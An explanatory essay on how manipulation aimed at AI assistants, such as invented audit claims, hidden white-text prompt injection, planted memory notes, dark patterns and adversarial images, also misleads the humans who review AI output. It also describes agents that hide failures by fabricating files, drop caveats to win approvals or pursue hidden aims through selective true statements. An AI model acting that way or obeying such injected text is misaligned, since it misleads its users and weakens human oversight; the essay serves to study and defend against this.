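# How manipulation aimed at an AI can also mislead its human reviewers

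## How a reviewer can inherit a manipulation

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor, check or override what an AI system does. Often a person, called a reviewer, checks an AI's output, proposed action or stored memory before it takes effect or before developers use it for training. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), and chatbot companies tell their users to check important answers. These arrangements assume that a person will catch what the AI missed. This assumption is less reliable when somebody is trying to mislead the AI, because the same material can also reach the person, directly or through the AI's answer.

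Suppose a food company needs a new refrigerated transport firm. Four firms send brochures, price lists and references, some 200 pages in all, and the purchasing manager asks an AI assistant to summarise them and recommend a firm. Supplier B states in its brochure that an independent auditor confirmed its 99% on-time delivery record. No such audit took place. The assistant accepts the claim as fact, ranks Supplier B first and drafts a contract, which goes out only if the manager approves it.

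### Three ways to approve the wrong supplier

The manager might open the brochure, read about the audit and believe it. This is direct exposure, in which the reviewer sees the same manipulative material that the AI processed. Checking the source, usually a sensible precaution, makes things worse here because the manager finds that the brochure agrees with the recommendation and becomes more confident. Only evidence from outside the brochure, such as a call to the auditor, would show that the claim is false. Supplier B could also mislead the manager without a false statement, by reporting its delivery record for its one good year and omitting the rest. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the general point that selective disclosure can change a decision even when every disclosed fact is true.

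Or the manager might read only the assistant's one-page recommendation and believe its claim that Supplier B's record was "independently verified". In this case, called transmitted exposure, the reviewer sees only the AI's output, which passes on the manipulation through its claims, framing or omissions. A manager who would discount a boast in a sales brochure may well accept it as the finding of an assistant that has no stake in the sale. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports an experiment on a related problem, in which people saw wrong AI outputs with explanations designed to persuade. Their trust scores were nearly the same as for benign explanations. That comparison covers only the trials in which people relied on the explanation, so it is weaker evidence about reviewers who know the subject.

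The remaining possibility is that the manager clicks "approve" without reading anything. The false audit never touches the manager's beliefs, and the contract goes out anyway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for the way people who face many approval requests stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, an AI that writes and runs software, and by default it used to ask permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. On its own that proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe. A test with dangerous commands is more telling. People caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, by the account of the website Hyrax, and the rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. (Anthropic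 was making the case for replacing these approvals with an automatic classifier, which caught 89% of the same commands.)

A reviewer can check an AI's work and still miss a problem in it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and some found evidence of the defect and misread it. The recommendation of Supplier B is like a silent defect because it is complete and plausible, with no error message to prompt a closer look.

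### Why a sensible person goes along with it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when it is wrong, or to miss a problem that the automation did not flag. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in aviation research in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

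The definition covers two different errors. The manager makes a commission error if one of Supplier B's references complains of late deliveries and the manager approves the firm anyway on the assistant's word. The manager makes an omission error if Supplier B's insurance certificate has expired, the assistant's summary leaves this out and the manager never notices. An omission error is harder to catch because, unlike a commission error, it gives the reviewer no claim to inspect. This gives a manipulator a reason to make the AI drop a warning rather than repeat a lie.

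*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its incorrect recommendations. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Those students knew that the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

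In that experiment, students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, but the aid hurt their performance in the cases where it failed, which are the cases a manipulator tries to create. The students underrated the aid, putting its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, so a general awareness that the machine can be wrong didn't protect them. Professionals, who have more at stake than students in a laboratory, can be misled too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which very experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when a purported AI suggested the wrong category.

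A reviewer can also be affected by anchoring, the pull of a first value or answer on later judgements. If the assistant suggests €400,000 as a fair price for the contract, the manager will tend to negotiate from that figure, even if the right one is €300,000. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) named the effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked what percentage of the United Nations' member states were African. The median answer was 25 for people who started from the number 10 and 45 for those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Those starting numbers were visibly arbitrary, whereas an AI's first answer comes with reasons, so there is little basis for expecting a weaker pull.

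A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how the same facts are presented. "On time for 96% of deliveries" and "late with one delivery in 25" describe the same record, but a manager may well approve a supplier after reading the first and question the choice after reading the second. If the assistant repeats the wording of Supplier B's brochure, it also repeats the framing, and a manager who checks the facts will find nothing wrong.

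### Outsiders, and the AI itself

In the story so far, an outsider misled the assistant with false evidence. Supplier B could also have used prompt injection, which means placing text in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. For example, it could have added a line in white type on a white page telling AI assistants to rank Supplier B first. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes falsified documents, which give the AI false evidence to reason from, from embedded directives, which redirect what it does. The manager could receive the resulting recommendation without ever seeing the directive.

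Existing rules deal mostly with the first kind. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), a study of seller content aimed at AI agents, found that all 15 platforms it surveyed require sellers to be truthful about themselves, but none protects an AI agent acting for a human user. Such rules prohibit the invented audit but may not prohibit the hidden line.

An outsider can also influence the purchase well in advance through agent memory, the notes an AI system stores in one session and uses in later ones. If the assistant once stored "Supplier B is a trusted source", that note can bias a comparison it makes months later. Microsoft (2026) describes a very similar hypothetical case, in which a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button that plants a recommendation for a cloud vendor in an assistant's memory. Weeks later, having forgotten the click, the finance chief commits millions to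 that vendor on the assistant's advice. The technique is already in use. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this type in links sent by email, and they came from 31 legitimate businesses, not criminal groups. These figures count attempts, and Microsoft adds that success varied between assistants and over time. The person relying on the advice would find the manipulation hard to notice, because a corrupted memory can shape the assistant's answers without revealing where the idea came from. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) makes this point about content that agents pick up from social media.

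*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) reports experiments in which an outside provider, with no access to private information and no special privileges, could redirect a well-behaved agent's recommendations. This consistently made authorization of the provider's target more likely. The study classes the attack as a threat to the user's decision, which seems right because the provider manipulates the agent in order to get a contract signed.

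The AI itself can also be the source of the manipulation. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could happen without an outsider or any intent by the developer. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge deployed agents by signals such as how often users approve their work. A tired reviewer approves quickly, especially if the text is fluent and confident. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training favours the confident summaries, simplified plans and omission of awkward details that produced them. Reviewers then have fewer details to question and approve even more readily. In the supplier case, the assistant might stop mentioning that it could not confirm the audit because earlier recommendations with caveats won fewer approvals. Mitchell and colleagues infer this potential loop from incentives, but they cite evidence for a related behaviour,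 in which agents hide failures from their users by substituting other sources or fabricating files. For example, an assistant that could not open one firm's price list might fill in a plausible price.

A recommendation distorted by a supplier looks much the same to the manager as one distorted by the AI's training. Both are well written, the wording doesn't reveal the source of the distortion, and the evidence closest to hand is evidence the AI selected. In both cases, it helps to find evidence that neither the supplier nor the AI controls. An outsider's manipulation leaves a document, link or stored note that an investigator might find, while a habit learned in training leaves none. An outsider can also rehearse against the AI with little effort, but seldom against the particular person who will approve the contract, whereas training an AI on human approvals amounts to rehearsal against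 people.

Manipulation by the AI itself is a central concern in scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. For example, a second AI could search a 10,000-page bid for contradictions and show them to the manager, who could not have found them alone.

### The rate that matters

Anyone relying on a reviewer needs to know how often a person catches what misled the AI, and what changes that rate. The overall accuracy of a person working with an AI does not measure this, as Skitka's students show, and neither does the person's accuracy when working alone. A manager who picks the right supplier nine times in ten can be expected to stop nine bad recommendations in ten only if the manager's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. A brochure that deceives them both makes their mistakes related and produces a joint failure,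 in which the AI is misled and the reviewer fails to catch it.

It seems possible to change the rate. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI agent pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Those who also saw a running disclosure of the agent's manipulative tactics shifted their beliefs towards its objective 78% less than those who did not. The experiment measured beliefs, not approvals, and the AI was designed to manipulate, so the figure doesn't directly apply to a manager whose assistant has been deceived.

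Researchers who study attacks on AI have rarely examined that situation. In *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) searched a list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. They filtered the papers by keyword and by similarity to six human-related topics, checked the candidates by hand, and found nine that engaged meaningfully with any of the topics. The list leaves out most psychology and design research, so the count describes a gap in one field. Fan and colleagues also found that most attack studies that included people tested them and the models separately on the same altered input. The people in those studies decided without first seeing an AI's answer, unlike a reviewer.

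In their simulation, a person makes ten decisions in a row with advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time, while the person alone is right 90% of the time. The person keeps a running score of how well the AI has done, adopts its answer while the score is above a threshold, and decides alone when it falls below. The timing of an attack therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a single attack always causes an error and ends the person's reliance on the AI from then on. If the attacker strikes at the first decision, the person makes the other nine alone, and the expected error rate is (1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10, or 19%. If the attacker waits until the last decision, the person has followed the AI throughout, and the rate rises to (1 + 9 × 0.2) / 10, or 28%. When more attacks were available, the most damaging plan in the simulation used only two, one at the start and one at the end, with enough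 good answers in between for trust to recover. Further attacks mostly led the person to stop relying on the AI.

Suspicion works as a defence in this model because Fan and colleagues assume the attack cannot deceive the human. Once the person stops relying on the AI, their accuracy goes back to 90%. But a purchasing manager who becomes suspicious of the assistant and reads Supplier B's brochure instead will find the same audit there.

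## Sort the material by whom it can mislead

Reading the original helps only if it doesn't deceive the reader too. Supplier B's invented audit could fool a manager who opened the brochure, but a hidden instruction to AI assistants would not, because the manager would see an ordinary sales document that didn't justify ranking Supplier B first. Anyone setting up a review can therefore sort manipulative material by whether it misleads only models, only people, or both.

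The sorting is rough, since an item's category depends on the model, the form in which the model receives the material, and the reviewer's time and knowledge. It is still useful because it predicts how much a human check will add.

### Only models

Some material misleads an AI through content that a person cannot see or would find meaningless, such as white text on a white page, a string of nonsense characters or faint noise over a photograph. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) gives the example of a picture of a vase that an image classifier confidently labels a cat. Such an attack can succeed even if no pixel changes by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. A reviewer who sees the picture next to the label "cat" can reject the label without knowing about the attack.

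Here the reviewer can notice that the AI's answer is wrong without detecting the manipulation, but only by looking at the original and being able to judge it unaided. A manager who reads only the one-page recommendation has nothing to compare it with, and even for one who reads all 200 pages of brochures and price lists, a wrong ranking is harder to spot than the label "cat" on a vase.

Images altered to mislead models can sometimes mislead people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people altered photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. When neither answer was right, as with an aeroplane altered so that models would see a dog, people chose the category the alteration favoured more often than chance. When one answer was right,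 the alterations caused more errors than the same alterations turned upside down. In an experiment of the same design, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put that increase at roughly 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

The experiments in which Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit are more relevant to reviewers, who don't usually work from pictures flashed for a fifteenth of a second. People saw two nearly identical versions of a picture, say of an omelette, and had to decide which looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 levels, they picked the version the alteration favoured 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network did so 85.3% of the time. Across all sizes of alteration, up to 16 levels, the average bias in three experiments of about 390 people each was roughly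 3 to 7 percentage points. People asked only to classify a single altered picture made few errors even at 16 levels.

The effect is therefore real but very small, and it appears only when people are asked an artificial question. For practical purposes, faint noise misleads only models. Earlier studies disagreed about whether the effect existed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could often work out how a machine had labelled such a picture. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributed most of that agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour, and found that it fell to near chance under tighter controls.

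As developers make models more robust, attackers may be left mainly with material that misleads both models and people. One way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which exposes it to altered images while it learns, so that small changes no longer fool it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ordinary and robust models to design alterations, then showed people the altered images for 200 milliseconds. Alterations designed with an ordinary model barely affected people's answers, while those designed with a robust model changed about 90% of answers at the upper end of the range studied, and steered people to a chosen wrong category 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. This may be because once a model ignores meaningless noise, an attacker has to change features that carry meaning, and people respond to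 those too.

Hardened models still differ from people, however. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of hardened models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. Each of the four models matched an individual's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people matched it at least 85% of the time. The design forces an average near 50%, because when two models disagree over two options, exactly one matches the person. Better evidence comes from 17 other hardened models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so a human check would still catch errors that hardened models make.

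### Only people

Some material can mislead the human reviewer without misleading the AI. Supplier B's sales representative could take the manager to lunch, for example. The assistant, which never meets the representative, might rank the firms correctly, and the manager might overrule it. The persuasive explanations in *When AI Persuades* are a more technical example, because they influence the person without affecting the model. In such cases, the AI's unaltered answer may be more reliable than the reviewer's judgment.

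A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) inserted nine types into 55 live shopping, travel and media websites and had 29 people and five AI agents carry out tasks there. Some were pop-up advertisements with a close button that was hard to see. Three agents read the page's code, which could reveal the button, as well as its image, and they avoided these advertisements 93% to 100% of the time. People avoided them 86% of the time, and the other two agents, which worked from screenshots alone, did so 66% of the time.

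The order changed for advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. The screenshot agents avoided 84%, people 60%, and two of the three code-reading agents only about 46%, possibly because their software outlined the button but not the small word "Advertisement" above it. The differences between people and particular agents were not statistically significant for any single pattern, but the recorded runs support this explanation. The same design may mainly mislead the person in one product and the agent in another, so whoever sets up a review needs to know what form the AI's input takes.

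### Both

A plausible false claim, an appeal to authority, a misleading default setting or a misleading description of a proposed code change can deceive both a model and a person. Reviewers are weakest against such material because the original material supports the AI's answer, so comparing the two reveals no mismatch.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in breast imaging in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They point out that invisible noise may be easy for an expert to catch, because the AI's wrong diagnosis won't match the visible content of the image. They tested a harder case, in which a generative model inserted cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and removed it from cancerous ones. The changes reversed 69.1% of the diagnoses that an AI had got right.

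Five breast-imaging radiologists then tried to tell real images from fakes and identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. They were not making diagnoses, so the experiment didn't measure how often the AI and the radiologist are fooled together. But a radiologist who mistakes a fake for a real image has no visible reason to disagree with the AI. Training didn't reliably help. After studying 100 pairs of real and altered images, the two most experienced radiologists became worse at recognising real ones.

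### People and agents on the same dark patterns

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, compared agents, people, and people supervising an agent. They built 16 mock websites in the style of well-known shopping, social media and video services. Each mock site contained one dark pattern and a routine task, such as buying a product or posting a comment. Six agents attempted every task. Four were general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) with software for controlling a browser, and two were commercial agents built to operate a computer (Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator).

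The agents generally resisted overt pressure, such as false urgency or shaming, but rarely because they recognised it. No agent identified a dark pattern in its stated reasoning in more than six of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o, for example, avoided an emotional appeal by choosing the first reasonably priced item. Agents that noticed a pattern didn't always avoid it. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing information but left it ticked because the task didn't require them to touch it. Operator did best, avoiding 11 patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

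Tang and colleagues then recruited 22 people, who each did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising recorded runs of Operator. Supervisors could pause the recording. Letting it continue counted as approval, and skipping the task as disagreement. The participants didn't know beforehand that the study was about dark patterns.

People working alone did worst on the five patterns that had made Operator stop and ask. They avoided each of these less than half the time, and every other pattern at least 70% of the time.

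| Dark pattern | How it works | Avoided alone | Avoided while supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | A pre-selected setting assumes consent | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | Confusing wording, such as a double negative | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | The site demands more personal data or contact than the task needs | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced registration | An optional account looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
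| Hidden information | Important details look irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |

People and agents had trouble with similar patterns for different reasons. People skimmed for anything that "jumps out" and accepted requests to register because many real websites make them. The agents prioritized finishing the task over protecting the user. The difference was clearest when a website added an extra item to the shopping basket: seven in ten people working alone noticed and corrected it, while Claude 3.7 detected the duplicate and checked out anyway. This suggests a human check is most useful when a manipulation produces a visibly wrong result, and least useful when it relies on wording or consent that people habitually ignore.

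The benefit of supervision is harder to judge than the paper suggests. Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation while supervising in 14 of 16 tasks, but their table of results shows ten gains, four ties and two losses, so the 14 includes the ties. Each percentage also comes from only about 11 people. The improvement for bad defaults matches 4 of 12 people avoiding the manipulation when working alone and 8 of 10 when supervising. The decline for forced registration matches 4 of 10 and 3 of 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

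Averaged over the 16 patterns, avoidance rose from 72% to 85%. Much of that gain is probably due to the agent. Operator avoided 11 patterns unaided, so on those a supervisor could do well simply by letting the recording play. The five patterns in the table are a better test of the supervisor, and on those, average avoidance rose from 33% to 54%. Even this may overstate how well human supervision works in general, because Operator asks for confirmation. The four browser-controlling models didn't stop to ask on any of these five patterns.

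Supervisors often avoided a manipulation without identifying it, by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Asked whether they had noticed a dark pattern, 66% answered no while supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several had looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent chose, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." The display also took up their attention. Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and 13 said they had to guess why it had made a choice.

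*SusBench*, which Guo and colleagues presented at a conference in March 2026, supports the finding that people and agents share weaknesses. People avoided 67.5% of the manipulations inserted into websites, and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The same three types were hardest for both. People avoided hidden information 17.6% of the time (agents: 8% to 15%), pre-selected options 44.1% (agents: 13% to 37%) and trick wording 46.7% (agents: 34% to 52%). Both groups nearly always resisted guilt-inducing language and fake popularity claims. The manipulations were convincing enough that 25 of the 29 participants believed they came from the websites themselves. But the participants were young, well educated and frequent online shoppers, so other people may be easier to mislead.

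In a larger comparison, people were harder to mislead than agents. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents and 200 people on 600 generated tasks and 100 taken from real websites. On the generated tasks, the dark patterns succeeded against people 31% of the time and against agents 59.6% to 78.5% of the time. The gap was largest for misleading signs of popularity, which worked on people 17.7% of the time and on agents 60% to 94%.

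That last result seems to contradict *SusBench*, where agents resisted fake popularity well. The difference may be whether the manipulation bears on the task. In one *SusBench* example, a popularity claim is attached to a free trial that nobody asked for, and an agent can decline the trial and carry on. If the task is to buy the best air fryer, invented reviews look like evidence about which one to buy. Similarly, the false audit in the supplier case bears directly on the assistant's decision.

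All these agents used models from 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced, so the exact failure rates are probably out of date. But greater capability may not solve the problem. Cuvin and colleagues found that dark patterns succeeded 38.5% of the time against the smallest model in one family and 73.7% of the time against the largest. More reasoning also made one model easier to mislead. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing". With a large budget, it closed the pop-up, later reconsidered it as a possible sign of quality, and bought the product. However, larger models also completed more tasks, so smaller ones may have avoided some manipulations only because they failed the task first. GPT-5 also did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o, so the trend was not universal.

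### Why the weaknesses overlap

Some manipulation can mislead both an AI and its human reviewer even if they think in different ways. If a web page cites an invented audit or conceals a fee, the AI and the reviewer lack the same fact, and neither can find it by reading the page more carefully.

Models also seem to have learned some human responses to social pressure. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven persuasion principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, including authority, commitment and scarcity, on GPT-4o mini, an older model. Across 28,000 conversations, the principles raised its compliance with requests it should refuse from 33.3% to 72.0%.

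The group's follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), tested three newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In 126,000 conversations about making regulated drugs, persuasion tactics raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Appeals to authority, such as attributing a request to Marie Curie instead of a stranger, raised it from 25% to 35%. Getting the model to agree to an easier request first raised it from 47% to 83%. The models sometimes recognised the tactic in their reasoning, and reasoning made them more resistant than the older model, though not immune.

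Meincke and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that training text contains many examples of people deferring to experts, returning favours and keeping commitments. Developers then train models on human ratings, which reward polite and cooperative answers. The experiments show a similarity between model and human behaviour, but they had no human participants, and agreeing to a forbidden request is different from believing a false claim. They therefore don't measure how often the same manipulation would sway both a model and its reviewer.

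Research on AI judges, models that grade other models' answers, has the same limitation. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists biases that earlier studies had found in such judges, including deference to authority, a preference for longer answers, a pull towards majority opinion and a tendency to overlook fallacies. Many of these resemble familiar human biases. But to learn whether a human reviewer would correct the judge, researchers need to have both grade the same answer containing a planted error or false citation, because a human and a model can both defer to authority and still accept different fakes.

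The image experiments also suggest that people and models share some weaknesses because they learn from similar experience. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people were swayed by image alterations from two very different neural network designs, one of which doesn't resemble the human visual system. They concluded that people and networks respond similarly mainly because both are sensitive to statistical patterns in natural images. If so, switching to a model with a different design may not remove the weaknesses shared with people when both models learned from similar material.

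Missing information and learned habits need different remedies. A warning can help against visible pressure. When Cuvin and colleagues gave agents definitions and examples of dark patterns, the manipulations' success fell by an average of 12%, and when a second model pointed out the suspicious element, it fell by 28.6%. These measures helped most against urgency and signs of popularity, and less against misleading wording and layouts, which are harder to distinguish from the rest of the page. A warning about sales tactics might likewise make a purchasing manager more sceptical of Supplier B's boasts, but it wouldn't reveal that the audit never took place.

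## Trace what the AI's answer passes on to the reviewer

A manager who reads only the assistant's one-page recommendation never sees Supplier B's sales tactics, so a warning about them would do little good. The assistant has already restated the supplier's boasts in its own words. Following one claim from the brochure to the recommendation shows the problem the manager faces.

Suppose page 12 of the brochure has the line "Independently audited: 99% on time!" in large red type, with no auditor's name or dates. A careful reader might find that odd. The assistant condenses it to "independently verified on-time rate of 99%". A reviewer who reads only this summary can't see the red type or the exclamation mark, or that the brochure doesn't name the auditor. The claim now has the same even tone as the true facts around it, such as the size of the firm's fleet.

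The assistant then adds that a verified delivery record lowers the risk of spoiled stock, which is sound reasoning from a false premise. The page has room for only a few facts about each firm, so the assistant picks the ones that explain its ranking and leaves out a customer's complaint about late deliveries. The page also doesn't mention that the draft contract renews automatically for three years, and a manager who approves the page approves the renewal too.

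Supplier B had to lie only once. The other changes come from ordinary summarising, since a summary has to leave things out and readers like an even tone and a few reasons. The omitted step can also be an action on a computer. Security researchers have described approval dialogs that misrepresent what a person is approving, and agents whose replies hide that an attacker controls them.

### Summaries change the tone

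Language models often change the tone of text they summarise, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that this happened in 26.42% of cases, averaged over the models they tested. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. Models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews, another model labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted the pairs whose labels differed.

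Most of the changes were mild. In the earlier version, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, and at most 2.2% of summaries changed negative to positive. A summary that makes a source sound neutral can still mislead a reviewer, because warnings tend to be negative. Between 8.9% and 13.1% of the interview summaries presented a negative source as neutral, while 7.3% to 8.6% presented a neutral one as negative. The models were small or old (GPT-3.5-turbo is the best known), and current ones may do better.

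The published study also found that summaries gave extra weight to the early part of the text in 10.12% of cases. A supplier could exploit this by putting the audit on page 1 and the contract terms at the end.

To see whether a changed tone affects decisions, the researchers had 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. The gap is 32 percentage points, though the university and the paper both describe it as "32% more likely". The researchers chose examples with extreme changes in tone, such as from negative to positive, so the experiment shows that a reversed summary can reverse a decision, but not how much an ordinary summary would matter. The participants also only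 said whether they would buy headsets and radios, and nobody had asked them to check the summary.

*AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) examines a case where, unlike in that experiment, someone probably was manipulating the AI. Some sellers on Amazon refund customers who write them five-star reviews. Since August 2023, Amazon has shown an AI summary above the customer reviews. Its software extracts the most common keywords, then rates the tone of the reviews that mention them and ignores the rest. A small language model then writes a paragraph from the results.

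This procedure favours fake reviews. People who write about a product they don't care about tend to praise the same general merits, so fake reviews resemble each other more than real ones. They are also longer and more positive, so they supply more of the common keywords and count for more in the overall tone. A shopper who scrolled through 20 near-identical reviews might become suspicious, but in the summary the repetition looks like agreement among customers. Zhai and Ching point out that improving the current software's accuracy would make the bias worse, because the software would get better at finding the themes that fake reviews share.

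As Zhai and Ching expected, products more likely to have fake reviews had more positive AI summaries, even after allowing for star ratings and product category. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely buys reviews, fell by around 10%, while those of products more likely to have fake reviews rose by around 20%. This evidence is limited because Zhai and Ching mostly had to infer which products had fake reviews, for example from who sold them or from a website's credibility grades, and the two groups of products may differ in other ways. They tried to rule this out by looking at expensive products, for which refunds cost the seller more. Among these products, the differences in the summaries disappeared, as they should if fake reviews were the cause.

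*Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website but not an agency finding, reports that AI summaries inflated the tone most for hotels with lower ratings and few reviews. If that holds generally, summaries are least reliable for the options readers most need to be warned about. Zhai and Ching also cite earlier work in which AI summaries raised purchase rates and led people to look at more listings instead of reading more reviews, so fewer people were in a position to notice an inflated summary.

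### Wording that affects the AI and then disappears

The reviewer may not see the wording that swayed the AI. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave models the same facts worded neutrally, as gains, and as losses. Switching from gains to losses changed the category of the recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) in 32.41% of 6,644 cases. The most common change was from uncertain to no, and only 0.63% of cases flipped between yes and no. The advice was also more directive under the loss wording.

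*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found something similar in a shopping agent running on GPT-4o. The agent treated "25%" and "1 in 4" alike, but it preferred a product that nine in ten buyers keep to one that one in ten return, a preference equivalent to 22.3% of the price.

An experienced purchasing manager might recognise this trick in a brochure and discount it. But the assistant's recommendation contains only a ranking, perhaps with a confident sentence that should have been hesitant. The small number of complete reversals is only partly reassuring, because doubt in the assistant's answer is often what prompts a reviewer to look further.

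### Reasons for a wrong answer

Asking the AI for its reasons gives the reviewer more to check, but also more that could mislead them. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and could revise each rating after seeing an AI's verdict. Some people rated news headlines and others rated trivia. Some saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

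The wrong explanations could be quite specific. The AI supported a false headline about an event held by Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organisation, by describing a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by a little under half, or 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively. Most of the damage therefore came from the verdict, which is a reason to consider showing reviewers the evidence without one.

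Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. I would put less weight on this result than they do in their title.

 

An honest explanation mostly confirms what people already suspect, so they have little to change, while a deceptive one contradicts a judgement that was roughly right. Danry and colleagues also did not preregister the comparison.

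People who scored well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind had no significant protection from deceptive explanations. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline were, if anything, more likely to believe a false one after reading such an explanation. But people were less inclined to believe a false headline when the explanation, even if true, would not have supported the verdict. A reviewer can therefore usefully ask whether a reason, if true, would support its conclusion. That test would not expose the invented audit, because a verified delivery record would be a good reason to choose Supplier B.

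The participants had no source document to compare with the explanation, which a reviewer often has. The materials also had flaws. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, and gives as its deceptive explanation that the box is bright orange, which is correct. (That was a trivia item, so it doesn't affect the results for headlines.)

### True statements that mislead

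Checking every sentence would expose the audit but not a misleading selection of true facts. Suppose Supplier B is the cheapest firm, and the manager asks only about price. The assistant could show this with prices from any ten routes. If it picks the ten on which Supplier B has been most punctual and mentions punctuality in passing, its answer is correct and every sentence is true, but the manager overestimates the firm's reliability.

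*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models this problem mathematically. An AI gets one score, Φ, for its assigned task and another, Ψ, for some hidden aim. The paper assumes that the AI maximises Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight on the hidden aim, while keeping Φ at an acceptable level. If only one set of statements would complete the task, the AI could not pursue the hidden aim, but usually there are many, and it can choose one that serves that aim.

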